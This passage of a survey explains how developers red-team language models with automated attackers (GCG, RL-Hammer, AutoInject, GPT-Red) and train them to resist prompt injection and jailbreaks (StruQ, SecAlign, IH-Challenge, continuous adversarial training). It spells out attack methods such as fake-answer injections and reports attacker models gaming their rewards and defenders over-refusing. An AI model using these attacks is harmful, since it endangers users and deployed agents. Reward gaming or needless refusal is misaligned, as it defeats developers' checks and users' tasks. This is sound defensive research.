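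These methods need no training, but they start from scratch on every scenario. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed TAP up to 250 attempts per scenario. They consider such searches good for testing a finished model but too resource-intensive for generating thousands of training attacks. The attacks also tend to resemble human ones, because people wrote the instructions and examples.

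Models with safety training often refuse to write attacks, so Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They also found that changing the judge while keeping the same attacker made almost no difference to the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 25 attempts. A better judge only helped pick out the best of the 25 attacks, which a developer can do afterwards.

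### Gradient search

The best-known gradient method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), requires the target model's weights, a request, and a desired opening for the reply, usually words of agreement. It adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the end of the request, then uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps that should make the opening more probable. The program tries these swaps, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

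Eliciting words of agreement is a poor objective for prompt injection. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Learning to Inject* that an injected agent has to call a particular tool with exactly the right arguments, such as the attacker's email address, and a more agreeable model won't necessarily do that. Gradients also can't pass through an agent's tool calls. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of scenarios, compared with 11.2% for a plain instruction and 36.6% for TAP.

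GCG's attacks contain gibberish, which is easy to detect. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that flags improbable text. It caught 85% of GCG's attacks but none from an attacker they had trained by reinforcement learning. A model trained only on GCG's attacks might learn little more than to reject gibberish.

### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

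Developers can also train the attacker model with reinforcement learning. The attacker gets a goal, writes a prompt for the target, and earns a reward if a judge or a short program finds that the attack worked. Most of the computation happens during training. Afterwards, the attacker can write an attack for a new scenario without a search, and the developer can keep every successful attack from the training run.

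RL-Hammer, the method that Wen and colleagues published in October 2025, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each goal the attacker writes a group of attacks, which receive rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. Each attack's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The update raises the probability of the tokens in attacks with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Suppose two attacks in a group of eight succeed and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Older methods needed a second model to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

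Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 310 injection goals, with eight attacks per goal and 40 passes through the data, for a total of about 99,000 attacks. They call the number of queries the method's main limitation, partly because a company may ban an outsider who sends so many. A developer attacking its own model pays only for compute.

The researchers trained separate attackers for different targets and tested them on 100 new goals, with one attack per goal. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% of the time against GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. Before training, the same 8B model had scored 0% against both.

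The benchmark was easy for the attacker because the agent had only two tools, the one the user needed and the one the attacker wanted it to use. On AgentDojo, where agents have many tools, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 51%. But GPT-4o completed the attacker's task only 63% of the time even when the user asked for it, so 51% was not far from the maximum.

An attacker trained against one model often failed against another. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist injection, but only 1% of the time against GPT-5. To find a particular model's weaknesses, a developer therefore has to train the attacker against that model.

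### When every attack fails

If all eight attacks in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This problem, called sparse reward, occurs in nearly every group against a strong defender. With plain GRPO, Wen and colleagues reached about 60% success against Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against commercial and specially defended models, even after long training. Practising on an easy target first did not help, because the attacker overfitted to it.

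They solved the problem by training the attacker against an easy target and a robust one at the same time. An attack earned full reward for beating both and partial reward for beating one. The attacker kept learning from its frequent successes against the easy target, and occasionally one of its strategies also worked on the robust target and earned more. They also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, since an attacker doesn't need to stay good at anything else.

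Chen and colleagues instead gave failed attacks a score. Their program, AutoInject, stores the best attack found so far and asks another language model whether each new attack is more likely to succeed than the stored one. The probability of a "yes" becomes part of the reward:

R = α · (attack succeeded) + β · (user's task completed) + γ · (probability of being better)

Two attacks that both fail can now earn different rewards. The weight γ changes during training so that the comparison doesn't outweigh real successes once they occur.

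The attacker had only 1.5 billion weights and at most 260 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 36.6% of a set of banking scenarios against GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. The rate was 25.0% without the comparison and 19.4% without any updates to the attacker's weights. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, removing the comparison lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points, because real successes were common enough to learn from. The comparison is still one model's prediction of what would fool another, so an attacker could learn to write attacks that look promising but don't work.

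### Collapse onto one strategy

An attacker with a high success rate can still produce a poor training set, because its attacks may be too similar. The usual reward is the same for a new strategy as for another variation on an old one. Once a strategy works, the update makes it more probable, so the next group of attacks contains more of it. RL-Hammer's attackers each converged so completely that, as Wen and colleagues point out, one could discard the attacker and paste its usual opening and closing sentences around any goal. Different training runs settled on different strategies, so a developer could get some variety by training several attackers.

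Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing over three runs in which the defender was also training. Tava used the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. After 24 updates, the distance had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value, while the success rate of the attacker's first attempts against the untrained defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The distance did not fall steadily, and in two runs it rose at first.

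In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause of this loss of variety. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against a defender that was also learning, but only 50% against a frozen one. Updating the defender therefore delayed the loss without preventing it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so a reward for success alone would keep pushing the attacker towards attacks similar to those that had already worked. The study had only one run per setting, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

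Wen and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding variety too. Their attackers improved on every measure of variety, but when the researchers read the attacks, they mostly found the same strategy. When the reward counted overlapping words, the attacker changed capital letters and wording. When it used embeddings, the attacker put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection. When a language model judged similarity, the similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.00 while the attacks' success rate stayed at 98%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a similar failure with two methods that make the attacker's choice of tokens more random. Both increased the variety of tokens without restoring the variety of strategies.

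He and colleagues tested whether this matters for the defender by comparing RL-Hammer with PISmith, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found at least one successful attack in 69% of 560 training scenarios, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer, and it produced many more attacks to train on. But the model trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks was less robust. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded against it in 47.5% of test scenarios, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

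PISmith's data also gave the worse result in two of the three other comparisons. But there were only 40 test scenarios, and in every comparison except the first, the results differed by only one or two scenarios. The experiment is good evidence that training on more successful attacks doesn't always produce a more robust model, but it doesn't show that it usually produces a less robust one.

### Varied goals first, then novelty

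Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed an early remedy in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that prompted models write varied attacks that rarely work, while trained attackers write successful ones that are nearly all alike. They first had a language model generate thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. For example, one goal was to make an assistant urge its user to exercise every day, and the question was whether the reply did so. They then trained an attacker on all these goals.

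For each goal, the attacker wrote several attacks in a row and could see its earlier ones. From the second attack on, it earned a novelty reward:

novelty = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attack)

Before calculating the similarity, the program removed the part of each embedding that represented the goal, leaving mostly the style. Otherwise, attacks that used the same trick for different goals would have counted as varied. The program multiplied novelty by the reward for success, so the attacker needed both to earn a high reward. It also rewarded the first attack for staying close to an example written for that goal. It penalised long attacks because attackers had padded their texts, which made them appear original.

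The table gives the results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with varied goals | 89% | 0.31 |
| Trained with varied goals and novelty of style | 79% | 0.48 |

The novelty reward restored much of the lost variety but moderately lowered the success rate. Results differed a lot between runs, and the attackers often did not pursue their assigned goals. Half of the success reward came from a general content filter, which the attackers learned to trigger with any unsafe content. Those trained for novelty achieved the assigned goal in only 3% of attempts. In the prompt injection experiments, success depended only on a question specific to the goal, so the attackers could not take this shortcut. The attacker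 trained for novelty of style succeeded in 35% of attempts in these experiments, compared with 2% for prompting.

### Measuring strategies instead of wording

He and colleagues tried to reward new strategies directly. After each successful attack, a language model describes in general terms how the text diverted the agent, for example by pretending that the user's task is already finished. A program condenses thousands of these descriptions into a small dictionary of basic strategies. For each later attack, a grader estimates how fully the dictionary explains it, from 0 to 1, and the attacker earns an extra reward:

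coverage reward = success × (1 − share explained)

The attacker earns almost no extra reward for rewording an old strategy. The program periodically rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't benefit for long from a single new strategy or from returning to an earlier one.

To compare attackers, the researchers built a dictionary from each one's successful attacks and used it to explain attacks from an outside collection that imitates the formatting of chat messages. For attacks found against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at a score of about 0.20, while the new attacker's reached about 0.60. Models trained on the new attacker's output were also the most robust in all four comparisons. When Qwen3-4B was trained on that output with reinforcement learning, the strongest new attack succeeded in 20% of scenarios, compared with 27.5% after training on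 RL-Hammer's data. The new attacker also supplied the largest training sets, so variety may not account for the whole improvement. Because a language model writes the descriptions and does the grading, an attacker might eventually learn to exploit this reward too.

Other researchers have changed the search itself. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes methods that sort attacks into a grid of styles and topics and try to fill every cell. The grid guarantees variety, but only among the categories its designer thought of. Generative flow networks train the attacker to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward, so a strategy half as successful as the best one still appears half as often. This requires estimating the total reward over all possible attacks, and errors in the estimate can make training unstable or cause the collapse in variety that the method was meant to prevent.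 For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues used many different defenders because a single defender had often led the attacker to settle on a narrow class of attacks.

### Goals the attacker has not seen

An attacker is more useful if it can pursue goals that were not in its training, since new products create new ways to do harm. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model at NVIDIA to work from a plain description of a goal. A larger model turns the description into concrete examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging success. The attacker writes its attacks from the examples and disguises, and during training another model applies the rubric.

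The average success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training. On new kinds, the attacker that had done best in validation improved from 20.87% to 29.35%. An attacker trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals, but the researchers would not have chosen it based on the validation results. Most of what the attackers learned was therefore specific to the goals they had practised on. For some new goals, success peaked early in training and then declined. The new goals also had a different test of success, based on fixed programs. On a few of them, every attacker scored zero because the larger model had distorted the description.

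Training did not make the attacks more varied than those of the untrained model. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made some training runs fail completely.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov and colleagues measured how an attacker's success depends on the difference in capability between it and its target. They tested more than 600 pairs of models with four prompted methods of jailbreaking, on 50 harmful requests and with up to 25 attempts at each. Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both as fractions, the gap is

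δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

For the typical target, the share s of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once follows

log(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 80% on the test and the target scores 62%, the attacker succeeds on about 68% of requests, compared with about 9% when the scores are reversed. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, perhaps because many of these attacks rely on persuasion.

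The curve did not fit four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some had learned to refuse too much and that another was probably adversarially trained. A developer can therefore make a model more robust than its general capability would predict, though later Llama models fit the curve again.

The trend also applies only to prompted attackers. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training a weak model to attack might break the trend, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that it does. Their trained 8B attacker also jailbroke GPT-4o, a far more capable model, on 99% of a set of harmful requests.

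A developer whose newest model is its strongest has no stronger model to attack it with. If an older model finds few attacks, the new one may be robust, or the older one may be too weak to find its flaws. Either way, the developer gets few examples to train on, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning gets hardly any reward.

The closest substitute is a copy of the newest model with its refusals removed. On the typical curve, such a copy would succeed on about 31% of requests before any attack training, a high enough rate for GRPO to work. He et al. start their attackers from a copy of the defender, and OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its strongest model at the time. The developer can also let the attacker make far more attempts than an outsider could.

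After a model is released, the comparison gradually shifts in the attacker's favour, because the model stays the same while the models available to outsiders improve. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed models whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

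## Training the model on the attacks it failed

Each successful attack shows a developer one input that the model handles badly. The next step is to change the model's weights so that it handles that input, and preferably others like it, correctly.

### An early experiment with human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried training a model on the attacks it failed, using an artificial task at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model added one sentence to short stories, and a classifier was meant to block any sentence in which a character was injured. An attack succeeded if the classifier allowed a sentence with an injury.

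After training the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, the researchers attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. Contractors wrote the first attacks by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased them to produce more. In the third round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

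Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find an attack on the original classifier and 26 minutes on the final version. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Every version trained on the same number of examples, so the improvement came from the attacks rather than extra data. The classifier also got no worse on ordinary stories, where each version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. All versions blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but this did little damage because the story generator could write another.

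Doubling the attacker's work is useful, but anyone with an hour could still expect to find an attack. The contractors' later attacks were often borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character had died some time before. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found descriptions of direct injuries that the model still missed.

Developers have since replaced most of this procedure. Attacker models now write many of the attacks, a program or another model grades the results, and the training usually changes the language model itself instead of a separate classifier. Wallace and colleagues still list human red-teamers and real attacks on deployed products among the usual sources of training data. Developers also retrain far more often. Ziegler's contractors attacked a model that changed only once during a round, whereas an automated attacker can work against the defender's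 latest weights at every step.

### One attack under three methods

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) uses a harmless example of an injection. A user gives the model a text and asks for a recipe for the dish it names. The text names an omelette, but an attacker has added a question about the origins of yoga. The model should give the recipe, and the attack succeeds if the model answers the question about yoga instead. Let x be the whole input, y₊ the recipe and y₋ the answer about yoga.

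Supervised fine-tuning needs x and y₊. It minimises

L = −log π(y₊ | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after reading x. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more probable. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, trained models against prompt injection with this loss.

The drawback is that the formula doesn't include y₋. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters more for language than for images. A classifier with ten labels can hardly make "cat" more probable without making "dog" less probable, but a language model can produce an enormous number of texts. Even if the model gives each token of a 100-token recipe a probability of 0.9, the whole recipe has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Almost all the probability remains for other texts, so the answer about yoga can stay as probable as it was before training.

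Preference optimisation needs all three texts. The simplest idea would be to raise the probability of y₊ and lower that of y₋ by the same method, but this tends to make the model incoherent. DPO instead minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

Here π_ref is the frozen copy of the model from before training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, 0.1 in the SecAlign experiments. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in the outer brackets is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the recipe's probability unchanged and makes the yoga answer e^30 times less probable. The expression is then 3 and the loss about 0.05. Because the loss can't fall much further, training puts little pressure on the model to move further from where it began.

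On one 7B model, supervised training lowered the average log probability of the bad answers to about −140, and DPO lowered it to about −300 without making the good answers less probable. On a newer 8B model, the strongest automated search for attacks succeeded in 45% of 208 scenarios after supervised training and in 8% after DPO.

But DPO teaches the model only about the two answers in each pair, and someone has to choose both before training begins. The model might learn not to lecture on yoga but still add a line about it below the recipe, and nothing in the data would correct that mistake.

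Reinforcement learning needs only x and a grader r, which gives each response a score. It maximises the average score of the model's own responses:

J = E [ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x)

A common way to do this is to train the defender with the same GRPO update used to train attackers. Suppose the defender writes eight responses, six recipes and two about yoga, and the grader gives each recipe 1 and each yoga answer 0. Each recipe then has an advantage of about 0.58 and each yoga answer about −1.73, so the update makes the yoga answers much less probable and the recipes somewhat more probable. If one of the responses had failed in a different way, the update would have made that failure less probable too.

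Reinforcement learning can't teach the model a behaviour that it never tries. If all its responses fail, the model learns nothing, just like an attacker that never succeeds, so the developer may first have to show it some good answers. The model also learns whatever the grader rewards, including bad answers that the grader rewards by mistake.

Developers often combine the methods. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* describes using one training set, Hiera-Suite, for both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

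### StruQ and Meta-SecAlign

StruQ first changes the input format. An ordinary program puts reserved markers between the trusted instruction and the untrusted data, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The model then has to learn to follow only instructions that appear in the instruction part.

To teach this, Chen and colleagues left half of an ordinary collection of instructions and answers unchanged, so that the model would remain useful. In another quarter, they added an instruction from a different example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a fake answer and imitation markers before the added instruction, to make the first task look finished. The correct response was always the answer to the original instruction. The fake answer had to differ from the correct one, because otherwise the model learned to copy from its input.

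The program makes every attack before training starts by joining pieces of text, without the search that adversarial training originally involved. *SecAlign* (Chen et al.) reports that gradient search took more than 30 minutes per example, too long to run inside training. Training on the premade attacks still protected StruQ models well against simple hand-written injections, which succeeded at most 2% of the time with one attempt per scenario. Gradient search, however, succeeded against these models in more than half of scenarios.

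SecAlign kept nearly the same attacks and switched to DPO. This required no extra writing because the bad answer in each pair is the correct answer to the appended instruction, and the original dataset already contains that answer.

After SecAlign training, a 70B model completed only 6.2% of legitimate tasks on AgentDojo, down from 59.8%. The attacks in its training data always came at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model sometimes returned an empty response. The model also resisted every AgentDojo attack, so a test that measured only security would have missed the problem.

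Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts the injection at the beginning of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% contain a fake answer and must keep the injection at the end. Meta-SecAlign also uses the model itself, before any defensive training, to generate both answers. The good answer is the model's response to the input without the injection, and the bad one is its response to the injection alone.

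With both changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of legitimate tasks, and 1.9% of static attack attempts succeeded, down from 14.7% for the original model. With injections only at the end, it completed 15.5% of tasks. It did equally badly when the answers came from an old OpenAI model. GPT-5's answers were of high quality, but the model trained on them completed only 57.7% of tasks and let more attacks through. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model having to learn GPT-5's writing style as well.

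The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is mostly unexplained, though the training did stop the model from getting stuck in loops and from writing tool calls that didn't run. The rise is also specific to this model, since three others completed one to two percentage points fewer tasks after the same training. There is better evidence that the model learned the right distinction in a test where it had to reword commands without carrying them out. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training, so it could still work with text that looks like an instruction.

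Meta-SecAlign is still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. It trains models that answer without reasoning first, and Chen and colleagues expect that securing reasoning models will require reinforcement learning.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method teaches the model the text of a policy and trains it to apply that policy, rather than having it infer the policy from thousands of examples.

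The method has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt and the relevant part of the written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. Another model, which can also read the policy, discards poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the reasoning and answers, so the model has to recall the policy from its weights. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy scores new answers. The grader doesn't see the reasoning, so that the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that merely looks good.

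If a user encodes a forbidden request, for example, the model can decode it, work out what the user wants, recall the rule against it and refuse. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. This is one of the more direct attempts to teach a rule, because the model can apply a written rule to wordings it has never seen. But attackers can also target the reasoning. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red learned to write tool outputs that imitate the defender's reasoning, which the defender then continued as if it were its own.

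### IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a dataset for reinforcement learning on the instruction hierarchy, in March 2026. Each task has a high-ranking message that sets a rule, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a Python program that checks whether a response obeys the rule. A language model wrote the tasks, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only the tasks whose programs classified these samples correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand.

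The rules are deliberately easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi" or replying in valid JSON, a standard data format. If they were hard, an attacker could win just by making them harder, for instance by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. The defender would then fail because it can't count that many words, and training on the failure wouldn't teach it whom to obey. Some tasks combine up to six rules, and others require the model to extract one item from a message and print it in a strict format.

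The attacker can write only in the lower-ranking slot. Whether a response is correct therefore depends only on the higher-ranking rule, and the program that checks it remains valid whatever the attacker writes. However, relying on such a program means the dataset has to leave out jailbreaks, because no short program can recognise harmful advice.

At each training step, an attacker model without safety training reads the rule, drafts a message, tests it on the current defender, and revises it using the program's verdict. When its budget runs out, the defender trains on the last draft. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because it revises them against an increasingly strong defender. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the defender's other abilities.

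They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small commercial model, and its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In the most demanding test, 127 paid workers attacked the model and could revise their attempts as often as they liked. The bounty for beating a given system on a given type of task was usually $510. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the trained model, with an average of 52. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. As in Ziegler's experiment, successful attacks became harder to find, but people who kept trying still found some.

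Although the training included no jailbreak tasks, it also reduced unsafe responses to harmful requests, from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy. Scores in science and mathematics held steady, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on ordinary chat questions fell from 71% to 66%.

### When the grader misses the same failures

Even a simple program can grade attacks incorrectly. Wallace and colleagues describe a task in which the system message forbids emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Their attacker models often exploited such edge cases. A defender trained on this case could learn to avoid Chinese, which would make it less useful and no more secure.

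For jailbreaks, the grader is usually a reward model, a language model trained on human preferences to score responses. It may fail on the same attacks as the model it grades. If it gives a harmful answer a high score, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce that answer, and more training increases that likelihood further.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for attacks on the language model and its reward model at once. An attacker model builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and increasingly picks elements that have worked before. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one, and the reward model scores both. The language model responds to the same prompt, and a separate judge rates its response from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).

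When the reward model scores a harmful answer above a safe one, the pair goes into its training data, with the safe answer marked as better. When the language model gives a harmful response, the prompt goes into a set for reinforcement learning. Some prompts cause both models to fail and go into both sets. The researchers retrain the reward model first, because the language model then learns from its scores.

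Tests of the method used a language model with 1.7 billion weights and a reward model with 4 billion. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, safe responses rose from 75% to 95%. The same procedure with a general safety dataset more than twice as large reached 88%. When the attacker model tried again after the repair, 4.3% of its attacks exposed a failure, down from 63.5%.

Repairing the reward model seems to account for part of the gain. The language model responded safely to 86% of HarmBench when the researchers repaired it alone using 3,000 prompts, and to 91% when they repaired both models using only 2,000. The 4.3% comes from the attacker whose prompts supplied the training data, so it is weak evidence about other attacks. The method covers only single messages, and Liang and colleagues did not design it for adversarial suffixes.

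The judge could also have the same blind spot. On a sample of 100 responses, three human experts agreed with all of its "safe" ratings and 96% of its "unsafe" ones, and a model from another developer gave nearly the same ratings. This is reassuring for the kinds of harm in the sample, but any harmful response the judge fails to recognise never enters the repair data.

### Over-refusal

A defender that earns a reward whenever an attack fails has an easy way to earn it every time, which is to refuse everything. For prompt injection, the remedy is to make the reward depend on the user's task as well:

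reward = (attack failed) × (user's task completed)

A refusal now earns no reward, because it leaves the task undone. The agent has to read the injected web page, ignore the attacker's instruction and still find what the user asked for. In the GPT-Red training, Wallace and colleagues reward defenders for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task. StruQ and SecAlign apply the same idea to written answers, since the good answer in the omelette example is a recipe, not a refusal.

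Training a model to complete tasks is a good safeguard only if those tasks resemble real use. Every good answer in SecAlign's training data completed the task, but the 70B model learned to ignore its users because the user's instruction never came last there.

Some attacks, such as a request for a secret PIN, have no legitimate task behind them. Here IH-Challenge relies on its harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Guo and colleagues measured what happened when they left these out:

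| Training tasks | Robustness to attack | Harmless look-alikes handled correctly | Helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without harmless look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

The second model is slightly more robust but much less useful, so a developer who looked only at attack success rates would wrongly choose it. The look-alikes may also help mainly on tasks close to those used in training. On harmless tasks of that kind, the model's score rose from 79% to 100%, but on similar tasks from Tensor Trust, a dataset from an online game about stealing passwords, it went from 91% to 90%.

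Liang and colleagues found the same trade-off for jailbreaks. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, their repaired model wrongly refused 10%, compared with 7% before the repair. A version trained without the data meant to prevent over-refusal refused 19%, while its safety score on one set of harmful requests was only slightly higher, at 99% instead of 97%. They argue that most of the remaining failures are on ambiguous requests, and that training the model to avoid these too would sharply increase refusals.

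## Training against disturbances inside the network

Whatever its wording, an attack works by changing the numbers that a language model calculates from its input. In 2024, several groups of researchers tried disturbing these numbers directly during training, instead of searching for the words of an attack. They trained the model to respond safely under the worst disturbance they could find.

### The cost of searching over text

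These groups wanted a method that needed less compute than Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which *HarmBench* (2024) introduced alongside the benchmark of the same name. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, the gradient search over tokens. A full GCG search takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, or about 20 minutes per attack on a model with 7 billion weights. R2D2 makes 500 weight updates with eight attacks each, so full searches would have taken about 1,300 hours on one GPU.

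R2D2 shortens the search by keeping a pool of 180 attacks, each paired with the harmful reply it should elicit. Before every update, R2D2 improves eight attacks from the pool with only five steps of GCG against the model's current weights. The update makes a fixed refusal more probable and the harmful replies less probable. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

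The training still took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Afterwards, GCG succeeded against the model in 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust open models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks that didn't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each reply.

### Disturbing the embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) moved the search for attacks to the model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. Unlike a token, an embedding can change by any amount, so a program can use the small gradient steps that Mądry and colleagues used on images.

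Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful reply y₋ and a safe reply y₊, which is always the same one-line refusal. The program looks up the embeddings of the tokens in the request and adds a disturbance δ to them. It calculates which change to δ would make the harmful reply more probable, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this ten times. No token's disturbance may exceed a length ε, which for Mistral 7B was 5% of the average length of an embedding. The program then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to reduce

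L = −log π(y₊ | e(x) + δ) + log π(y₋ | e(x) + δ) − log π(a | q)

Here e(x) is the embeddings of the request, and q and a are an ordinary question and its answer. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable, the second as the harmful reply becomes less probable, and the third as the model gets better at ordinary questions. The second term could keep falling indefinitely, because a probability can always get smaller. In early runs it dominated the training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers set a cut-off beyond which it has almost no effect.

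They called this method continuous adversarial training (CAT). A second version, CAPO, uses a form of preference optimisation similar to DPO, in which the frozen copy of the model receives the undisturbed request. Comparison with this copy limits drift, so CAPO does not need to train on ordinary conversations.

Finding one disturbance takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's shortened search. One weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a whole training run took about 708 times fewer passes with CAT than with R2D2, and 299 times fewer with CAPO. But they assumed 2,000 updates for R2D2, whereas *HarmBench* reports 500, so the true ratios may be only a quarter as large.

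This training might not have helped against text attacks. A disturbed embedding usually matches no token, so no attacker could type it. Real attacks also often add dozens of tokens, which a small change to the original request can't reproduce. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore tested the trained models against GCG, PAIR, and AutoDAN, an evolutionary search that writes readable jailbreaks. The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, and the share of 40 harmless commands that the model answered.

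| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

Resistance to disturbed embeddings carried over unevenly to text. After CAT, PAIR succeeded as often as before against Phi-3-mini and almost as often against Mistral. Even the Phi-3-mini model with three zeros complied with 17.5% of requests when the prompt began with 64 examples of compliance. When the researchers ran CAPO on another small model without disturbances, GCG succeeded almost as often as before training, so the improvement came from the disturbances. Training with one gradient step instead of ten gave a similar improvement, much as Wong and Rice had found for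 images.

Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were blunt commands, so models learned to refuse commands, and the disturbances did not correct this. A model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands it was given. It refused to tell a story when ordered to but told one when asked politely, and asking politely also got it to help with a dangerous request.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain mathematically why the method works. They prove a bound on the error of a simplified transformer that solves regression problems while its input is under attack. The bound gets smaller as the disturbances allowed in training get larger. But the proof covers only attacks that alter the last few examples in a prompt, which are analogous to adversarial suffixes, so it doesn't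 explain resistance to attacks that use role-play or a polite question.

### Disturbing deeper layers

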